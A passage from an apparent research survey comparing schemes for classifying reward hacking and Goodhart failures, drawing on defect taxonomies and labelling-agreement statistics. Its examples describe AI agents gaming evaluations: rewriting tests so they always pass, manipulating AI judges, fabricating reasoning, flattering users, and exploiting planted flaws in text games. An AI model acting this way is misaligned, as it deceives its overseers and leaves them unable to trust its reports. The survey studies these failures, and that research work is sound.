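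They have not proved either conjecture. The argument for the threshold depends on the net benefit of manipulation growing steadily with capability, which they have only partly verified. They also assume that an evaluation never covers more as agents improve, which may be wrong if developers keep replacing the evaluator with newer models. But the scenario doesn't require an agent that sets out to deceive, because complicated work is harder to check even if nobody made it complicated on purpose.

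The distinction affects how a developer should improve an evaluation. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* recommends evaluating more qualities in the Goodhart regime and making the existing evaluation harder to weaken near the threshold. A developer could look for the change by planting the same faults in the work of weaker and stronger agents. If the checks catch the faults in the weaker agents' work but miss them in the stronger agents' work, more checks of the same kind are unlikely to help.

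## Do crossed schemes work, and can people apply them consistently?

Recording both a failure's source and its mechanism is worth the extra effort only if the second label adds information and different people would choose the same one. Researchers in AI safety and software engineering have tried several schemes with more than one dimension.

### Nine kinds of mistaken belief

The scheme that looks most like a crossed table comes from the research organization Convergence Analysis. Mateusz, who wrote it up, represents a designer's beliefs as a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. In the simplest diagram, an intervention affects the target, which affects the measurement. The designer may be wrong about the diagram's structure (which arrows exist), its functions (how one variable affects the next) or its randomness (how the chance components are distributed).

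The second dimension is how the mistake arose. In a learning failure, the belief was wrong from the start. In a transfer failure, it was right when the designer formed it, but something changed before the designer acted. In a non-interference failure, it would have stayed right if the designer's own action had not upset it. This gives nine cells, which can be filled with invented examples about an office manager who orders more bleach to get cleaner floors:

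| | Learning failure | Transfer failure | Non-interference failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Offices that use more bleach are cleaner only because they also employ more cleaners | The office replaces its tiles with carpet, which bleach doesn't clean | Staff dislike the fumes and stop wiping up their own spills |
| Function | Twice as much bleach doesn't clean twice as well | The supplier switches to a stronger product, so the old dose is too high | Bleach wears away the floor's coating, so each later dose cleans less |
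| Randomness | Large spills are more common than the manager assumed | A canteen opens next door, and spills become more frequent | Wet floors make people slip and spill more often |

Mateusz describes the second dimension as "not the main focus" and sorts real examples only by the first. One structural example is Alzheimer's research, where researchers long tried to develop drugs against the amyloid plaques found in patients' brains. The plaques may be only a symptom, in which case removing them might not help.

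The third column is the hardest to defend. Mateusz concedes that, strictly speaking, nobody can change a correct causal diagram by intervening on its variables. If wet floors make people spill more, a complete diagram would have included an arrow from bleach to spills, so the manager's diagram was wrong from the start. The same argument applies to the fumes and the worn coating. All three examples in the column could therefore move to the top left cell, as structures that the manager learned incorrectly.

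The first two columns are easier to tell apart, but Mateusz considers the difference unimportant for the post's purpose, since a designer needs a diagram that is right when they act. The difference matters more to someone choosing a remedy. Better data would have corrected the belief that bleach explains why some offices are cleaner, but the manager could not have foreseen the problem with the carpet from any amount of data about tiles.

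The rows are not fully separate either, because a designer usually has to know which variables matter before working out how they interact. One of the post's examples could go in two rows. People used to believe that moderate drinkers were healthier than non-drinkers, but the apparent benefit largely disappeared once researchers accounted for the many non-drinkers with a history of alcohol abuse. Mateusz lists this as a functional error, a mistake about the shape of a curve. But past abuse affects both present drinking and health, so leaving it out is also a structural error.

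Garrabrant's four categories fit the table unevenly. As Mateusz interprets them, causal Goodhart belongs in the structure row and extremal Goodhart in the function row, while adversarial Goodhart belongs in the transfer column and could occur in any row. Regressional Goodhart arises when the intervention affects the measurement directly as well as through the target. The direct effect is an extra arrow, which suggests that this category also belongs in the structure row. None of the four belongs in the randomness row, even though its examples include regression to the mean, the statistical effect most like regressional Goodhart.

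The typology is also a limited precedent for crossing source with mechanism. One of its dimensions records the content of the designer's belief and the other records its history, but neither records how optimization acted on the mistake.

### Four places and three forces

Wang and colleagues, whose survey comes from a language research group at Fudan University, also use two sets of terms. They sort reward hacking by what the model exploits, which gives four levels. Separately, they explain it by the three forces of compression, amplification and co-adaptation. Their summary of the levels links each one mainly to a single force:

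| Level | What the model exploits | Example | Force emphasized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that usually go with high scores | Padding an answer | Compression |
| Representation | The evaluator's inability to tell real work from an imitation | Inventing the reasoning behind a correct answer | Compression |
| Evaluator | Weaknesses of the judge | Writing text that manipulates an AI judge | Co-adaptation |
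| Environment | Tests, logs, tools and sensors | Rewriting a test so that it always passes | Amplification |

A crossed scheme would have twelve cells, but the survey uses only four, so it pairs levels with forces instead of crossing them.

The three forces also can't serve as a second label without changing the theory, because Wang and colleagues argue that reward hacking results from all three acting together. For example, they link padded answers to compression, because a reward model reduces many aspects of quality to one number that length still affects. But they also attribute padding to training that pushes hard on whatever raises that number. If every failure involves every force, naming the forces can't separate one failure from another. A researcher could instead record how strong each force was, but would need a way to measure them.

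The levels are also harder to assign than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues list sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, at the feature level. Later they distinguish a model that inserts phrases such as "I agree with your perspective" from one that builds an argument to fit the user's beliefs and leaves out the evidence against them. They place the second form at the representation level, and they expect simple penalties to work only on the first. A developer who looked up "sycophancy" in the summary could therefore choose a remedy that removes the flattering phrases but leaves the one-sided arguments.

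Reasoning models pose a similar problem when they fill their work with repetitive self-corrections that look like careful thought. Wang and colleagues discuss this behavior under long-windedness, a feature-level exploit, but it could equally count as imitation reasoning.

The survey also treats the four levels as a forecast in which models pass from one level to the next as they become more capable. But the level at which a failure occurs does not always show how capable the model is. Whether an agent can rewrite its tests depends on file permissions as well as on its ability, so a fairly weak agent may reach the last level if a developer leaves the files unprotected.

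### Defect types and triggers at IBM

Software engineers have more practical experience of crossing two labels. *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992) described a method that IBM was testing on its own products. A programmer who fixes a defect assigns it one of eight types, depending on what the correction changed. An "assignment" defect needs a change to a few lines, such as those that set a starting value, while a "function" defect affects a major capability and needs a formal design change. The defect also gets a label for its trigger, the condition that allowed it to surface, such as a heavy workload or a new kind of hardware.

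Defect type and trigger resemble source and mechanism. A defect type locates a fault in the product, much as a source of error locates one in the designer's setup. A trigger describes how a previously harmless fault began to cause trouble, and optimization makes a gap between proxy and goal harmful in roughly the same way.

However, Chillarege and colleagues use "orthogonal" in a different sense, mainly to describe categories that are distinct and mutually exclusive, so that a programmer can easily choose one. They don't require a defect's type to be unrelated to its trigger.

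Each label was informative by itself. In one component, the number of defects almost doubled in the final period, and nearly half of them were function defects. This suggested a faulty design, which a new design review would address better than more testing. But the researchers chose this component because they already knew about its history of problems, so the method explained a known failure rather than predicting a new one.

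Classifying an IBM operating system's defects by trigger showed that boundary conditions (values at the edge of the permitted range) were the leading trigger of defects that corrupted main memory. Engineers had assumed that most of these defects surfaced because of timing, but timing triggered only 12.4% of them. Chillarege and colleagues concluded that inspecting the code for boundary conditions would find more of these defects than testing many hardware configurations, at the same cost or less.

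The best example of using the two labels together is a design review. The product had to interact closely with other products, but the reviewers had found no interface defects when checking its compatibility with them. This could mean either that the design was excellent or that the review was poor. The researchers looked at who had taken part and found that the reviewers lacked experience with the other products, and a second review followed.

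This is a real benefit, but the evidence for it is modest. Chillarege and colleagues do not report how many defects the second review found. They also credit the trigger with exposing the weakness, so a count of triggers alone might have been enough. Their results come from pilot projects with no comparison group, and they had not yet established what a normal distribution of triggers looks like. The method was at least quick to learn and use, with about three hours of training and up to four minutes to classify each defect. *Test and Development Process Retrospective* (Chillarege and Prasad, 2002), a later case study, used triggers to investigate why one product's testing had fallen behind, without needing to cross them with anything.

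The missing interface defects were informative because the researchers expected to find some. A missing category of proxy failures could be informative for the same reason. Suppose a company's coding agents can edit their own tests, but its records contain no causal failures. Either the agents are well behaved or the company's monitoring misses what they do, and someone should find out which. The gap is informative only if the company expects environment access to produce causal failures fairly often.

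A crossed table of counts is most useful when the two classifications are related. If they are unrelated, the totals in the two separate lists are enough to estimate how many cases each cell will hold. The table adds information only where a count differs from that estimate, either because certain pairs of categories belong together or because something has gone wrong. If the classifications were completely independent, describing a single failure would still require both labels, but the table as a whole would add nothing to the totals.

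The IBM method labels a defect by its correction, which is harder to apply to reward hacking. Chillarege and colleagues reject labels for where a defect entered the product, because programmers have to guess. They prefer to label the correction, which the programmer has just made and knows well. For AI agents this can be misleading, because the label then depends on which repair the developers chose, as it did for the StarCraft agents that left their zone.

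### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who study computer reliability use an ordered chain instead. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A fault can stay dormant for years, and an error can disappear before it reaches any user, for example when the program overwrites a wrong value before using it.

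The chain from fault to error to failure fits the cleaning robot. The designer creates a fault by putting the score counter within the robot's reach, but the fault has no effect while the robot only mops. It becomes active when training leads the robot to type in a high score. The false number in the counter is the error, and the office that stays dirty is the failure. A table with one column for sources and one for mechanisms can record the same facts, but it has no place for a fault that has not yet done harm.

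Crossing is still necessary with the chain, because each stage has its own classification. Avižienis and colleagues describe faults from eight viewpoints with two values each, such as whether a fault lies inside or outside the system and whether someone introduced it maliciously. This gives 256 possible combinations, of which they consider only 31 likely. Many of the others make no sense, since a fault caused by cosmic rays, for example, cannot be malicious. They accept these empty cells and list the combinations worth using.

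Avižienis and colleagues also separate an attacker from the weakness the attacker uses. A hacker's script is an external, malicious fault, while the programming mistake that lets it in is an internal, accidental one. A single break-in therefore has two entries, which supports recording an adversary separately from the other mechanisms. Multiple entries also help when nobody is attacking, because, as they note, system failures often turn out to have several coexisting faults. People using a crossed scheme that allows one source per failure have to pick one.

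The most useful idea for classifying proxy failures may be that the chain repeats, because one component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. A language model that pads its answers is an example. Wang and colleagues explain that people often find complex answers hard to judge and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. In the rating process, this is an observation limit. A reward model trained on the ratings learns to reward length, which is a reward design error for the language model. Two researchers could therefore name different sources for the same padded answer and both be right, if one began with the raters and the other with the reward model.

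The same shift between levels led Krakovna and Kumar to change one of their classifications. In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart’s Law*, they first placed mesa-optimization (training that produces a model with its own objective) in the same gap as tampering. In an update they moved it to the robustness gap, because it can occur even when the running system rewards exactly the right thing. They added that it becomes a specification problem again "one level down". Anyone applying a crossed scheme would first have to say which system they are describing.

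### One label with several meanings

People also disagree because they define the labels differently. Manheim and Garrabrant say regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for high scores also selects for the random errors in them. Krakovna and Kumar say it occurs when even the best objective that a formalism can express has its maximum in a different place from the goal. This can happen without any randomness. Mateusz excludes independent random variables, because an intervention cannot affect them, and requires a direct route from the intervention to the measurement.

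Suppose a robot mops most of the floor but sometimes throws a sheet over a mess. Both actions raise its score, but only mopping makes the floor cleaner. On Mateusz's definition this failure is regressional, because the robot's behaviour affects the measurement by two routes. Manheim and Garrabrant would call it causal, because throwing the sheet intervenes on the path between goal and metric. Their own standard case of regressional failure, a contest that a robot wins partly through random camera errors, falls outside Mateusz's definition. A researcher who combined data from people using these two definitions would be counting almost opposite things as regressional.

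Tampering is also classified inconsistently. Krakovna and Kumar classify it as causal, whereas Gao, Schulman and Hilton reserve the adversarial category for models that actively manipulate a proxy. An agent that edits its own tests fits both descriptions. Recording the adversary separately mostly resolves the disagreement, because the scheme can then label the mechanism as causal and the agent as the one exploiting it. The competing definitions of "regressional" are harder to reconcile because they differ on the mechanism itself.

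Even one person may not classify a case the same way twice. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy*, a forum post, applies the four categories to an everyday proxy, agreement. When two people who disagreed talk for a while and end up agreeing, it is usually a sign that they reason and communicate well. But someone who pursues agreement for its own sake can go wrong in all four ways. They may favour people who merely misunderstood them (regressional) or, in the extreme, prefer an exact copy of themselves (extremal). They may also attract flatterers (adversarial) or pressure others to agree, believing that this improves everyone's reasoning (causal).

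Power was the difficult case because people agree more readily with their boss. The writer first classified this as adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and finally adversarial again, and asked whether anyone wanted to argue for extremal. Subordinates who flatter a manager to get ahead look like adversaries. But a well-meaning manager may notice that speaking forcefully brings agreement and do it more often, without anyone being hostile.

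Part of the trouble is that "power" names a variable rather than a failure. A manager who chooses advisers by how often they agree will select people who are afraid to object. This is a regressional effect as long as the manager does nothing to frighten them. A manager who seeks promotion to win more arguments is intervening, so the effect is causal. Whether subordinates exploit the manager's preference is a separate question. The writer's changes of mind may therefore come from putting several situations under one heading, and a fuller description of each would have made the choice easier.

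The boundary between regressional and extremal was also unclear. The writer observed that sharing a background with someone and being an exact copy of them involve the same type of error in very different amounts, and set the boundary at the normal range of human experience. One reader proposed a stricter rule, under which a proxy fails regressionally if optimizing it stops working immediately and extremally if it works for a while first. That rule would classify a robot that begins by closing its eyes as regressional, although Manheim and Garrabrant would call it causal.

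Despite these doubts, the exercise was worthwhile. The causal category was the most useful, because a long list of examples turned out to fall into three groups. Categories can help people think of possible failures even if they can't support reliable counts, since thinking of the same failure twice does no harm in brainstorming.

### How often do people agree?

Counts require people to agree, and researchers commonly measure agreement with Cohen's kappa. It compares the observed share of agreement, P_o, with the share that two people would reach by chance, P_e:

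κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Shape of Code's *Classification of code updates* (2026) describes a study in which two people sorted 215 changes to the Linux operating system into four kinds of maintenance. They agreed on 192, or 89%. But most changes fell into two categories, so two people who chose at random in the same proportions would have agreed on 45%. Kappa is therefore (0.89 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.8. Of the 23 disagreements, 21 were between corrections and improvements.

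Several studies have tested versions of IBM's scheme. In *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, El Emam and Wieczorek (1998) used inspections from a real software project in Germany, where two inspectors first examined the code separately and classified what they found. In *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification*, Falessi and Cantone gave 112 second-year students six hours of training and then three hours to classify 24 defects planted in short pieces of code. An analysis on Shape of Code used data in which five people labelled a defect's impact, meaning the quality it harmed, such as performance or usability.

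| Label | People | Defects | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect type, 11 categories | Two pairs of inspectors | 99 and 41 | κ = 0.66 and 0.82 |
| Defect type, 6 categories | 112 students, two of them later excluded | 24 | 57% for an average pair |
| Impact, 13 categories | Five raters | 962 and 675 | κ of about 0.3 in both |

By the guidelines El Emam and Wieczorek use, values above 0.6 are good and values below 0.4 are inadequate. The students' result corresponds to a value of roughly 0.5, assuming all six categories were equally likely by chance.

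The inspectors had several advantages over the five raters. They worked on the project, could see the code, and classified only what was wrong with it. The raters probably had no connection with the projects and had to infer a defect's consequences from a written report. Shape of Code describes their poor agreement as unsurprising, because some of the impact categories require specialist knowledge. The inspectors' figures are limited to defects that both members of a pair had found, which were fewer than a quarter of those recorded. When El Emam and Wieczorek simulated both inspectors classifying every defect, kappa almost never fell below 0.6.

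Agreement also varied a great deal between categories, so an average can obscure a category that people apply inconsistently. Falessi and Cantone report that the students chose the most popular label for a defect 69% of the time on average, but 83% of the time for defects in checking data and 48% for defects in algorithms.

None of these figures concerns proxy failures, but they suggest that people would agree more often on sources than on mechanisms. A source is like a defect type because someone with access to the setup can check for it, for example by looking at which files an agent could edit or what a camera could capture. To identify a mechanism, people have to judge why the proxy diverged from the goal, often from only a log of what the agent did. They would still disagree about some sources, such as the robot's eyelids, which are both a sensor and something the robot controls.

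El Emam and Wieczorek also improved a scheme by merging two categories, "data" and "assignment" defects, that one pair of inspectors often confused. This raised that pair's kappa from 0.66 to 0.73 and left the other pair's at 0.82. The same test could show whether people can separate extremal from causal failures. If merging those two categories greatly increased agreement, the definitions would need work. Merging them permanently would lose a useful distinction, though, because their remedies differ.

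### What disagreement does to a crossed table

Crossing the two schemes makes disagreement more frequent because two people must match on both labels. If they agree on the source in 80% of cases and on the mechanism in 70%, and the disagreements are unrelated, they will choose the same cell 56% of the time.

Labelling mistakes can also hide a real association. Suppose that 90% of failures with environment access are causal, compared with 19% of those without it. If people mislabel one mechanism in five at random, the table will show about 74% and 31%. El Emam and Wieczorek warn that the usual statistical test for such tables can give misleading results when one of the labels is unreliable.

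A different kind of mistake has the opposite effect and creates an association between source and mechanism. If someone labels failures causal because the agent had access to its tests, the association in the table will be perfect. Good agreement between labellers does not protect against this, since two people who follow the same shortcut will agree every time. It would be safer for one person to label the source from the setup and another to label the mechanism from the agent's behaviour, without either knowing the other's answer.

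Roth and colleagues planted flaws in text games. They argue that manual inspection is too slow for large studies and that language models can be unreliable judges. Their program records every use of a planted flaw, so two researchers who examine the same run will always get the same result.

The program applies its definition consistently, but the definition may still be wrong. In Wordle, for instance, the agent's instructions give the rules of the game but do not prohibit reading other files, so some people might not regard opening the solution file as cheating. Roth and colleagues point out that agents which hacked once nearly always did so again in later games, and that some acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them. This is good evidence that many of the recorded hacks were deliberate, but it does not show that all of them were.

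When researchers plant a flaw, they know the source of the error but can still disagree about the mechanism. One of the planted bugs is in a Sudoku program that lets players enter zeros and then ignores them when it checks for a win, so an agent can win without solving the puzzle. One researcher might call the failure extremal, because the agent reached boards on which a win no longer indicates a solution. Another might call it causal, because entering zeros affects the result without contributing to a solution.

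Two people can apply Garrabrant's sampling test to the same failure and classify it differently if they sample different boards. If one samples boards completed by people who follow the ordinary rules, every winning board is a solved Sudoku, so the failure disappears and looks causal. If the other samples boards filled at random with digits from 0 to 9, nearly all of the few winning boards will contain zeros, so the failure remains and looks extremal.
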